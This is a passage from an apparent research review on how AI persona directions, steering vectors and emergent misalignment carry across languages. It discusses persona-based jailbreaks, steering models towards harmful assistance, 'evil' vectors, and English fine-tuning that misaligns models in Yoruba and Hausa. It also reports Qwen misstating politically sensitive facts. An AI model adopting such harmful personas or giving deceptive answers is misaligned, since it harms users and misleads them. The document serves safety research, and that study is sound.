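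The axes also seem to run from practical help to literary performance in almost every language. Yoo and colleagues examined them with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a push at a middle layer would change the words a model is likely to write. The word that best matched the assistant end was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four, and another word in Chinese. At the other end, the Chinese word for "eternal" was among the top ten matches in 27 languages.

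The readings were less clear for languages in which the model had little training text. The best match for Swahili was "subsidies". When the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary, the top token was a comma for Javanese and an invisible hyphen for Burmese.

High-resource languages were closest to English at every layer, followed by medium and then low-resource ones. The gap between these groups narrowed towards the later layers, which is a little surprising because models usually turn shared meaning into words of a particular language there. A pair of axes compared only at layer 32 may therefore look more different than it would at a later layer.

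### Shorter axes where there is less text

The length of the axis correlated with web share even more strongly than its direction did, at 0.904. A short axis means the model's activations differ little between ordinary assistant answers and role-played ones. Some of the correlation reflects the general size of activations, which averaged 123 in Greek and 184 in Chinese. Dividing each axis by the average activation size in its language lowered the correlation to 0.820.

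A likely reason is that Qwen plays characters less convincingly in languages it knows less well. Only 38% of its role-played answers in low-resource languages got the top grade, against 82% in high-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues therefore rebuilt every axis from all the answers, regardless of grade, and the correlations hardly changed (0.774 for direction and 0.908 for length). This rules out the unequal number of usable answers as the cause, but not poor role-play, because the unfiltered answers include the poor ones and the filtered set excludes them only if the judge can grade role-play accurately in languages such as Burmese.

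The cause may also be how models represent lower-resource languages in general, rather than anything specific to personas. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) compares 30 languages in nine models and finds that, in most layers, representations in lower-resource languages are less spread out. If a model separates Swahili sentences less clearly in general, it will also separate its assistant from its characters less clearly in Swahili.

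### Other explanations for the trend

Web share correlates with many other properties of a language, and Yoo and colleagues checked three of them, including tokenisation. Text in a rare language gets split into more and shorter tokens, and averaging over many fragments could blur an axis. They ran regressions on both web share and tokens per character. Only web share still predicted the axis's length, but both predicted its direction, with coefficients of 0.485 for web share and −0.429 for tokenisation. On its own, tokenisation was more strongly correlated with direction (−0.875) than web share was (0.774). So the link between web share and the axis's length is fairly robust, but a good part of the link with its direction may come from how the text is split.

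Similarity to English mattered less. A standard measure of how much two languages' basic vocabularies differ no longer predicted the cosine once Yoo and colleagues included web share. But basic vocabulary is only one part of similarity. When Zhou and colleagues compared single-language models, difference in syntax best predicted how similarly two models represented the same sentences.

They also cut every default answer to its first 96 tokens to test whether longer answers produced the pattern. The correlations for the default state barely changed. This check doesn't cover the whole axis, which also depends on the role-played answers.

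No native speaker checked the translations, and no human graders checked the judge outside English. Both problems are probably worst in the low-resource languages, where they would push the results in the direction Yoo and colleagues report. They also point out that a correlation with web share doesn't show that web text is the cause. Showing that would require the model's training data, or models trained on deliberately varied amounts of each language.

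The trend does appear in two other models. The table gives correlations with web share, and its last row covers how far a language's default answers lie along the English axis.

| | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the English axis | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.482 |
| Length of the axis | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.529 |
| Default answers along the English axis | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.657 |

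Google trained Gemma 2 mainly on English, and Gemma shows the pattern strongly, as expected. The correlations in Llama are much weaker, although Llama officially supports only eight languages. How much a language's web share matters therefore seems to depend on the model. Yoo and colleagues ran the steering experiment only on Qwen.

### What an English floor would do

Lu and colleagues used English answers to set Qwen's capping floors, one for each of layers 46 to 53. Yoo and colleagues took the average default activation in each language, projected it onto the English axis at those layers and subtracted the English floor. The result was positive only in English. In the other 30 languages, the model's ordinary assistant answers were below the floor on average, and the shortfall was generally greater in languages with less web text.

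An English cap would therefore act on ordinary answers in all 30 languages, though it is meant to act only when the model has drifted out of character. This conclusion comes only from projections, because Yoo and colleagues did not run capping in these languages or grade the resulting answers. The effect of capping on safety and quality in them is therefore unknown.

The count of 30 out of 30 is also less striking than it sounds, because the floor is close to the English assistant's average projection and a language needs to be only slightly lower than English to fall below it. The size of the shortfall and the reason for it matter more.

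Yoo and colleagues suggest that in a low-resource language the model starts nearer to the role-playing end of the axis, so a smaller shift would take it fully into a character. But a projection reflects every difference between Swahili and English text, including those unrelated to character, so the default state could be lower on the axis simply because all Swahili text is.

Their figures from the persona-vector method make such an offset more likely. The average default state projects at 47 in high-resource languages and at 20 in low-resource ones. The distance between assistant and role-played answers along the English vector equals the length of a language's own vector times its cosine with the English one. Using the averages for each group, that is roughly

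high-resource: 17.5 × 0.918 ≈ 16

low-resource: 8.9 × 0.713 ≈ 6

If all these figures come from the same layer, role-played answers in high-resource languages lie at about 47 − 16 = 31, still well above the ordinary assistant in low-resource languages, at 20. Most of the drop from 47 to 20 therefore seems to be an offset between languages rather than a difference in character. Otherwise, a model giving everyday advice in Swahili would be further out of character than one playing a ghost in Spanish.

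A developer could correct an offset fairly easily by collecting default answers in each language and setting a separate floor for each, without building a new axis. The smaller distance is harder to deal with because a separate floor wouldn't change it. The assistant and a full character are only 6 units apart, compared with 16 in high-resource languages, so the natural variation between answers will more often put a harmless answer below the floor or leave a bad one above it.

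### Steering with the English axis

Yoo and colleagues also tested how much the difference in direction affects behaviour. They used 315 harmful requests from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which native speakers had translated into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They combined each request with a jailbreak that asks the model to play a harmful character. Then they steered Qwen at its middle layer along the language's own axis, the English axis, or a random direction as a control. They scaled the steering strength to the typical size of activations in each language.

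Another LLM judge graded the answers. Without steering, 51.1% gave clear and useful help with the harmful request. Strong steering towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away from it raised it to 57.7%. Since the two directions had opposite effects, the steering probably did more than disrupt the model. Garbled answers could still explain some of the fall to 22.9%, because they cannot count as useful help.

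Whether the axis came from English or from the user's language made little difference. Steering away from the assistant along the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than steering along the English axis. Steering towards the assistant along the language's own axis produced less harmful assistance than the English axis at every strength, but the gap was statistically significant only at the mildest strength, where it was 1.8 points. At high strength, both axes reduced harmful assistance by similar amounts.

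These gaps are far smaller than expected from the geometry. The English and Swahili axes have a cosine of about 0.41, so a push along the English axis moves an activation only about 41% as far along the Swahili axis as an equal push along the Swahili axis itself. If behaviour depended only on that movement, English steering would have been much weaker in Swahili.

One possible explanation is that the two axes share the part that controls harmful behaviour and differ mostly in parts that have little effect. Another is that a strong push is more than enough, so even 41% of it has nearly the full effect. The results fit the second explanation reasonably well, since the language's own axis had a clear advantage at the mildest positive strength but not at the highest.

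The nine-language average may also hide larger gaps in some languages. Without steering, Qwen gave no worst-grade answers in Chinese, so the rate in the other eight languages must have averaged about 57%. Swahili, which has the lowest cosine, could have a much larger gap than Italian.

Two points is also a sizeable share of the effect of steering away from the assistant, which raised harmful assistance by only 6.6 points even at a strength of −0.50. Steering towards the assistant lowered it by 28 points, so the choice of axis matters much less for a developer doing that.

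Steering with the English axis seems to work reasonably well in other languages, at least in Qwen and against this one kind of jailbreak. That doesn't make an English cap safe to use in those languages. Steering adds the same push wherever the activation starts, but the size of the push from capping depends on the starting point, so an offset between languages matters for capping.

Yoo and colleagues used the unsteered answers to test their idea that a smaller shift is enough in low-resource languages. They measured how far the most harmful answers lay from the default state along the English axis, as a fraction of typical activation size. The distance averaged 0.080 in high-resource languages, 0.072 in medium-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource languages. The trend fits their idea, but each group has only two or three languages, and the 95% confidence intervals for the high- and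 low-resource groups overlap slightly (0.066–0.094 and 0.041–0.070). The distance would also be shorter if activations in low-resource languages were less spread out.

Yoo and colleagues group languages differently here than in the rest of their work. Deng and colleagues, who used older web-share figures, list Bengali as low-resource and Indonesian as medium. In their list of 31 languages, Yoo and colleagues move Bengali up to medium and Indonesian up to high, but they keep Bengali as low-resource among the nine. The "low-resource" averages for geometry and for behaviour therefore cover different languages. The correlations are unaffected because they use each language's actual web share.

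### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, yet its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average cosine with the other 29 languages is even lower, at 0.509. Noise is an unlikely cause, because the Chinese axis is the longest, at 28.25 against 23.17 for English, and a longer axis should be easier to measure. Qwen 3 also doesn't seem to represent Chinese separately in general, since the cosine for sentiment is 0.985.

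By two measures, a cap set at the English threshold might work better in Chinese than in many languages whose axes are closer in direction to the English axis, despite the low cosine between the Chinese and English axes. Chinese default answers lie closer to the assistant end of the English axis than those of any other non-English language. The distance between assistant and role-played answers along the English axis is also large, about 28.25 × 0.621 ≈ 17.5, or three quarters of the English distance.

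The Jacobian lens matched the assistant end of the Chinese axis most closely with "mitig", the beginning of "mitigate", and "adherence" was also among the top words. It matched the other end with casual English words such as "really", "funny" and "guys". Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant is partly a rule-follower. Qwen models avoid or misstate politically sensitive topics, and the researchers argue that training a model to do this in Chinese could have changed its wider character, much as training on insecure code does in emergent misalignment.

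The evidence for this is mixed. They cite *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), which found that Qwen 3 32B often gives false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answers correctly and so must have the knowledge. But the questions shown in that paper are in English. If the same training also shaped the English assistant, it cannot easily explain why the two axes differ.

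Other work suggests that censorship does vary with language. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that models from Chinese developers refused political requests outright less often, and deflected them more often, when the requests were in Chinese. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models, not including Qwen, 145 questions about Chinese politics. Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an older Qwen model refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, though some refusals in that study came from models that lacked information about the person.

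Chinese training text could also have this effect without any censorship by the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. An Anthropic analysis described in The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* found that Claude emphasises different values in different languages, so such differences are not limited to China or politics.

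A simpler possibility is that Qwen was trained on so much Chinese text that it learned a Chinese assistant largely independently of the English one. This would explain both the unusual direction and the great length of the axis. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so Chinese probably makes up a larger share of its training data than of Common Crawl. For languages with less text of their own, the model may rely more on a shared pattern for the assistant, and Spanish may stay close to English because the two languages and their web text are similar.

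Testing Gemma and Llama could help decide between these explanations, because their American developers did not have to follow Chinese censorship rules. If the Chinese axis is just as unusual in those models, censorship training is probably not the cause. If it follows the general trend in them, both censorship training and the amount of Chinese text in Qwen remain plausible, and telling them apart would require a model trained on as much Chinese text but without the political restrictions.

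## Trait vectors taken from one language and used in another

In nine languages, steering with the English Assistant Axis worked almost as well as steering with each language's own axis. A vector for a harmful trait may transfer less evenly. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this in a workshop paper, *Cross-lingual Transfer of Evil Vectors Is Directionally Asymmetric*. According to a summary by Yoo and colleagues, persona vectors for "evil" transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the gap is or whether vectors from low-resource languages work at all.

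The reported asymmetry favours developers, who usually extract a vector in English and apply it in other languages. How much they can rely on this asymmetry depends on what causes it.

### Why one direction might work better

Cosine similarity alone cannot explain the asymmetry, because it is the same whichever language the vector is taken from. The cause must be how researchers measured the vectors, how long the vectors are, or how the model responds in the target language.

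A vector from a low-resource language probably contains more random error, which wastes part of the push. For the Assistant Axis, the noise-corrected cosine of 0.41 between English and Swahili and the agreement between repeated runs in each language give the expected movement along the other language's true axis:

English to Swahili: 0.41 × √0.969 ≈ 0.40

Swahili to English: 0.41 × √0.886 ≈ 0.39

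Error of this size makes a difference of only about 5%. It could be larger for "evil" vectors, because refusals may leave few usable examples.

Vector length could matter much more. Yoo and colleagues' vectors for the assistant character were about twice as long in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. If researchers apply the same coefficient to these vectors without first rescaling them to length 1, the high-resource vectors shift the model's activations about twice as far. The asymmetry would then come mostly from this procedure.

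Alternatively, the model may play villains badly in low-resource languages. A Swahili "evil" vector might then capture awkward writing as much as malice, and collecting more answers would not fix this. The same weakness should also hinder transfer from English, because an English vector would struggle to produce a convincing villain in Swahili. Weaker safety training in the target language could still favour transfer. Deng and colleagues found that models comply with harmful requests more often in low-resource languages, so weaker steering might be enough.

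Findings on other kinds of transfer differ on whether the source or the target language matters more. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) tested classifiers that detect euphemisms. Those trained on English had an F1 score of 0.86 on Turkish euphemisms for death, while those trained on Turkish scored 0.38 on English ones (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). The study suggests that English is a better source because models are pretrained on so much of it. But *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found that transfer gains from fine-tuning depended mainly on how receptive the target language was.

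Researchers could separate the two by also testing each vector in its own language. Write E(H→L) for the effect in a low-resource language of a vector from a high-resource one. If the quality of the source and the responsiveness of the target simply add up, then

source advantage = ½ × [E(H→L) − E(L→H) + E(H→H) − E(L→L)]

target advantage = ½ × [E(H→L) − E(L→H) − E(H→H) + E(L→L)]

Suppose an English vector raises an "evil" score by 30 points in Swahili, and a Swahili vector raises it by 10 in English. If the English vector raises the score by 40 in English and the Swahili vector raises it by 20 in Swahili, the asymmetry is due entirely to the source language. If those same-language effects are instead 20 for English and 40 for Swahili, it is due entirely to the target language.

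In this test, researchers should give the vectors equal length and reduce the number of English examples until English vectors from repeated extractions agree with each other no better than Swahili ones do. If vectors taken from English still work better than those taken from Swahili, researchers could extract a new Swahili vector from malicious and ordinary answers written by native speakers. That would show whether the model's poor role-play in Swahili was the problem.

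In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), directions from Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly to other languages, which is unsurprising because they had no useful effect even in the languages they came from.

### Personality learned from English dialogue

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, studied the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 English dialogues for a high level of each trait and another 10,000 for a low level. They then subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned weights to get a personality vector. A personality vector changes the model's weights, while a persona vector changes its activations.

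They then added these vectors to Korean and Chinese models that other developers had built from the same Llama model. For Korean the formula was

new weights = original + 0.6 × (Korean model − original) + 1.4 × (personality model − original)

To reduce interference between the two changes, they dropped some of the weight changes at random and scaled up the rest. The models answered a personality questionnaire in interview form, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The extraversion scores were:

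| | With high-extraversion training or vector | Unmodified | With low-extraversion training or vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (fine-tuned directly) | 4.48 | 2.80 | 1.95 |
| Korean (vector added) | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| Chinese (vector added) | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

The high-extraversion vector raised the score by 1.29 points in Korean and 1.50 in Chinese, not far below the 1.68 from direct training in English. The low-extraversion vector lowered it by only 0.15 in Korean and 0.12 in Chinese, compared with 0.85 in English. The comparison is rough because the English models involved no merging. The Chinese model also had less room to fall because it started closer to the bottom of the scale, but the Korean model had more room than the English one.

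Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode personality and not just English wording, and the rise in extraversion supports this. The result is also more encouraging for corrections that change weights than the fact-editing experiments, in which edits made in English hardly carried over to Chinese. Training on thousands of dialogues may change something more general than editing a single fact does. However, the questionnaire mostly measures how a model describes itself, and neither Korean nor Chinese is a low-resource language.

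### An English correction in nine other languages

Persona studies rarely report steering results for each language. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a reasoning skill. Language models often accept an argument because its conclusion sounds plausible, even if it doesn't follow from the premises. The researchers tried to correct this with steering based entirely on English syllogisms.

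They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the activations whether a syllogism was valid. They also averaged the activations for the valid syllogisms the model had judged correctly, and did the same for the invalid ones. When the model read a new syllogism, the probe chose a class and the steering moved the activation towards that class's average, C:

h → h + α(C − h)

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

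| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78 → 97 | 73 → 90 | 59 → 87 | 64 → 92 |
| German | 64 → 90 | 67 → 90 | 57 → 86 | 61 → 81 |
| Spanish | 65 → 91 | 72 → 92 | 54 → 85 | 60 → 85 |
| French | 67 → 90 | 69 → 91 | 58 → 88 | 63 → 86 |
| Italian | 64 → 89 | 70 → 91 | 61 → 83 | 60 → 74 |
| Russian | 62 → 84 | 68 → 84 | 60 → 82 | 59 → 74 |
| Chinese | 66 → 89 | 66 → 81 | 55 → 82 | 59 → 74 |
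| Bengali | 64 → 78 | 67 → 73 | 59 → 70 | 61 → 57 |
| Telugu | 71 → 73 | 64 → 73 | 63 → 74 | 59 → 50 |
| Swahili | 63 → 68 | 64 → 67 | 53 → 66 | 56 → 63 |

In Qwen, the average gain was 24 points across the six high-resource languages other than English, but only 7 points across Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. An English vector can therefore be much less effective in Swahili than in Spanish, even if English is a better source than Swahili.

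The probe seems to cause much of the loss. For Qwen, its accuracy fell from 97% in English to an average of 87% in the other languages, and for Mistral it fell from 93% to 81%. When the probe was right, steering produced the correct answer at least 97% of the time outside English in all four models. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Maraia and colleagues set α to 1, which reduces the formula to h → C. Steering then replaces the activation with a typical one for the class the probe predicted, so the model's answer mostly matches the probe's prediction.

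Mistral's 50% score in Telugu is no better than guessing. Its bias scores also match those of a model that gives every syllogism the same verdict. This would happen if an offset like the one that affects capping put all the Telugu activations on one side of the English boundary. A developer could therefore have a correction that works in Telugu but a detector that triggers it at the wrong times.

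Simpler corrections also transferred better. The researchers tried small neural networks in place of the class averages. When the probe was right, Mistral with these networks answered correctly about 92% of the time in English but only 48% in other languages. With a linear version, it scored 82% in English and 76% in other languages.

Steering with the class averages made the models only about 2% worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. But Maraia and colleagues measured this in English and the six other high-resource languages, so the effect in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili is unknown.

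### Raising a trait and lowering it

If adding an English "evil" vector makes a model's Swahili answers malicious, the vector must affect something that can produce malice in Swahili. Subtracting the vector may still fail to make a malicious model safe, because the harmful answers may also depend on features the vector doesn't affect.

Amplification and suppression also need different controls. Random damage rarely makes a model coherently malicious, so successful amplification is fairly good evidence that a vector has the intended meaning. But damage can easily reduce harmful answers, so researchers testing suppression have to check that the model still works well in the target language.

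A lower trait score can be misleading, as Sun and colleagues' English-only subtraction experiment shows. Subtracting the high-openness vector lowered openness from 4.24 to 2.28. Subtracting the low-openness vector should have raised the score, but it fell to 3.44. All five traits scored lower than in the original model, whether the researchers subtracted the high or the low vector. The models also began to add disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. Sun and colleagues suggest that subtraction removes a general ability to converse, which the vectors share, along with the trait.

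The clearest test of suppression across languages concerns unsafe tool calls rather than a character trait. A tool call is a model's request to run a function, such as one that filters job applicants. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations just before the model responded and weighted them by how often the model went on to propose a harmful call. The study extracted a vector in each of five languages, including English, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, and tested each vector in all five.

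In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against a vector from the same language reduced the rate of harmful calls by 44 percentage points. A vector from another language reduced it by 20 points, about 45% as much. When amplifying the trait, a vector from another language kept slightly more of the same-language effect, about 57%. The reduction and amplification tests used different system prompts, so this small difference may not mean much.

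The Hindi vector reduced harmful calls in Hindi by 40 points, but vectors from other languages reduced them by only 5. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning, where features chosen to help Korean or Thai only partly helped Bengali and Telugu.

Resource level cannot fully explain these results. In a Qwen model, the English vector transferred worst of the five, although English has the most text. Similarity between the languages also seems to matter, since transfer was strongest between Spanish and Portuguese, whose vectors had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.95. But vectors with high cosine similarity did not always have large effects. Those in Ministral 3 8B were the most similar on average, at 0.90, yet had the smallest effects, partly because the researchers had to use weak steering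 to preserve ordinary tool use.

Bonás and colleagues could not test suppression in Qwen, because the model proposed no relevant calls in the 340 responses they used to choose a steering strength. The same problem would arise with an "evil" vector in a model that already behaves well, so suppression tests need a misaligned model or an effective jailbreak.

A vector built from all five languages, without any Arabic data, reduced harmful calls in Arabic by 22 points in Llama. Pooling languages is therefore promising for those in which researchers cannot extract a good vector, although the Arabic test had only 11 scenarios. The researchers also checked ordinary tool use only in English, so damage to tool use could account for some of the reduction in other languages. Estimates of the reduction also varied by grader, ranging from 12 to 39 points across three LLM judges in the larger Llama 3.1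 70B.

No comparable test seems to exist for sycophancy vectors. Native speakers would need to grade the answers in such a test, because subtracting an English sycophancy vector could remove ordinary courtesy in a language whose speakers are more formal, yet leave the model just as likely to agree with a false claim.

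## Misalignment trained in English and tested in eight languages

In steering experiments, researchers deliberately push a model along a harmful direction. A developer is more likely to cause misalignment by accident, by fine-tuning a multilingual model on English data that turns out to contain bad advice or insecure code. This fine-tuning alters weights that the model also uses to process every other language.

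In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Joana da Matta, Anu Adesina and colleagues tested whether such damage spreads. They fine-tuned the 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya models on harmful English text, then looked for emergent misalignment in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The models cover more than 70 languages and come in several regional versions (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, *Tiny Aya*, 2026).

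Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, though unevenly, which is evidence that training in English can misalign a model in languages as distant as Yoruba. The researchers found signs of a shared misalignment direction, and transfer was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with it. The published abstract gives no rates for individual languages and does not explain how the team graded answers or measured the overlap. Cohere, which makes the models, said in its July 2026 overview, *Tiny Aya in the wild*, that the full work would be public soon.

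### How English training could affect Yoruba answers

The proposed explanation is that training on harmful English data moves the model along a direction for bad character. Since the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way across languages, a Yoruba question passes through the part that the training changed. Another team in Cohere's overview found that most of Tiny Aya's internal features are shared between languages, which makes this explanation more plausible.

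The mechanism is easiest to see in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In its simplest form, rank 1, the addition is r kᵀ, like the fact edits described earlier. For an activation h and original weights W, the layer's output becomes

Wh + (k·h) r

The push r points the same way in every language. Its size depends on k·h, which measures how closely the activation h matches k, a pattern learned from the English data. If k·h averaged 10 for English questions and 6 for Yoruba ones, the push in Yoruba would be 60% as strong as in English. Transfer could also weaken in later layers, which have to turn the push into harmful Yoruba text. English fact edits barely carried over to Chinese, so k presumably responds here to something broader than the wording of an English prompt.

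The meaning of the link with overlap depends on how overlap is measured. If it is how far each language's activations lie along the direction before the harmful training, a developer could use it to predict which languages are at risk. If it is the cosine between directions extracted from misaligned answers in each language, the result is partly circular, because a language with few misaligned answers yields a noisier direction, which lowers its cosine with any other. Drake and Eberstadt ran into this problem in English, where one of their fine-tuned models gave too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

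Low overlap would not rule out transfer either. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues trained a rank-1 addition whose direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with their main misalignment direction, yet the two had similar effects later in the model.

Seven languages besides English are also very few for establishing a trend. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and Hausa and Yoruba differ from Portuguese in many ways other than overlap. Separate rates for the three South Asian languages could be especially informative about how much transfer depends on the writing system. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts, while Hindi and Marathi share a script.

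*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a shared persona. The study measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's activation space. After training, prompts closer to the centre tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The study found no general misalignment direction that transferred between models.

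On this account, Portuguese would show more misalignment than Yoruba simply because the model's representations of Portuguese questions are closer to those of the English training text. The Tiny Aya findings fit both explanations. To separate them, researchers could check whether overlap with the misalignment direction still predicts harmful answers among prompts that are equally far from the training data. This matters in practice because removing one direction can work in every language only if the languages share it.

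### Low rates in a weak language

A low rate of misaligned answers in Yoruba could mean that the misalignment did not transfer to Yoruba, or that the model writes Yoruba too badly for a judge to recognise the harm.

The usual test makes this hard to tell. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer typically counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Some researchers then divide by all answers and others only by the coherent ones. An invented example shows the difference:

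| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
| Coherent answers | 95 | 40 |
| Coherent and misaligned answers | 19 | 8 |
| Misaligned, as a share of all answers | 19% | 8% |
| Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers | 20% | 20% |

By the first measure, the model looks more than twice as safe in Yoruba, although its coherent answers are equally likely to be harmful in both languages. The judge can also introduce error. Vetter and colleagues instructed it to reserve a coherence score of 0 for text that is "not even valid English", so a judge that applied this literally would reject fluent Yoruba.

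The second measure is fairer but still depends on which answers remain. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models after fine-tuning them on 13 harmful datasets. Coherence fell in every model, with the largest average drop, 26.5 percentage points, in Qwen3 8B, so the remaining answers may not have been typical.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, and corrected each for how often the model already showed it:

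Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 50% to 75%, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has covered half the remaining distance to 100%. Averaged over the eight models, training on one dataset of wrong mathematics produced no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions but a Δ of 0.31 for deception. So a model that gave no misaligned answers to those questions in Hausa could still be unsafe in Hausa. Domingues and colleagues did not compare languages, but their method could be used to do so. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Testing such controls in Hausa would show how much of any change there comes from English fine-tuning in general.

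Activations can also help show whether a model's answers look harmless only because it writes a language poorly. Drake and Eberstadt found that the misalignment direction was readable in the base version of Qwen2.5, before the training that turns it into an assistant, but steering that version along the direction mostly made its text incoherent. A model could similarly represent a harmful character in Yoruba without being able to express it. If harmful training shifts its activations as far along the direction on Yoruba questions as on English ones, and the Yoruba answers still look harmless, the model's poor Yoruba is the likelier explanation. Later training that improved its Yoruba might then bring out the misbehaviour. Tiny Aya's regional versions offer another check, because if poor fluency lowers the rate of misalignment in Hausa, a version that writes better Hausa should show a higher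 rate.

### The training method can decide the outcome

The Tiny Aya result comes from one family of small models. Drake and Eberstadt's work on Qwen2.5, which used English questions, suggests that the result could change with a different training method.

The first experiments tested whether the misalignment direction can cause harm by itself. The direction was taken from one fine-tuned model and added to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. In the largest test, 3.55% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.90% for a random direction of the same size, 0.38% for a direction representing sentiment and 0.55% with nothing added. The effect is small but spread over all eight questions, and the second model had no harmful training that could explain it. A similar experiment could test transfer between languages by taking a direction from English answers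 and adding it to a model with no harmful training as it writes in Hausa.

The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code, noted earlier, partly reflects how much freedom each method allows. LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions the update to each weight matrix can use. When the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on this code, its share of misaligned answers fell steadily as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, moved the model slightly away from the persona. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a tightly limited method uses the existing bad character because that is an easy way to fit the data, while full fine-tuning can learn insecure coding as a separate skill.

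However, full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment, and with bad medical advice it produced about 22% misaligned answers. The low-rank effect also disappeared in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank. If the persona carries misalignment between languages, training on the same English data could cause misalignment in Hausa under one method and only in code under another. Developers cannot assume that the Tiny Aya result applies to a model of another size trained in another way.

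The harmful direction also varied with the training data. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice, after rescaling the activations to remove similarity that comes only from the model's most variable dimensions. The highest cosine after rescaling was 0.27, between code and medicine. The cosine between finance and sports fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Removing the code direction from the medical model did not stop its misbehaviour. So a direction that tracks misalignment well across languages after one kind of training may not track it after another. Rescaling would also be a useful check on cosines between languages, which may include some of the same background similarity.

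### Villains in the training text

If models learn harmful personas from pretraining texts, the language of those texts could affect how well the personas transfer. Vetter and colleagues looked for such texts among a million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics. They sampled the documents from an open collection because the developers of the four models they studied have not published the training data. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 features that cause misalignment when used to steer a model.

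Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or abusive control, often from blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. Sarcasm features instead responded to mocking text on almost any subject. These documents can activate a feature without having created it, and Vetter and colleagues did not test whether removing them from pretraining would weaken the persona.

Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When a language model turned the same material into new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.42%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers made from random documents gave a rate of 3.96%. Fine-tuning may make the assistant adopt a villainous persona the model already has. If the assistant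 is much the same in English and Spanish but differs more in Swahili, a villainous persona adopted in English should also appear in Spanish, and perhaps less clearly in Swahili.

Vetter and colleagues sort the documents by topic, not by language, so their results do not show whether the villains come mainly from English stories. A feature in Gemma 3 for advocating lethal force raises the probability of words for murder in several languages, so at least some harmful features can affect output outside English. A fuller test would rank documents in Hausa, Hindi and other languages, and check whether the same features respond to villains in those languages' literature.

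### Fine-tuning in other languages

The effects of harmful training can also spread from languages other than English. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) describes fine-tuning two models on 100 harmful requests and answers, either in English or translated into one of eight other languages. Whichever language the researchers used, unsafe answers became much more common in the others too, while the models kept their general knowledge. But this training teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, which is narrower than emergent misalignment.

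Fine-tuning on harmless data can also have uneven effects on safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers in each of nine languages. They then tested each fine-tuned model on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on.

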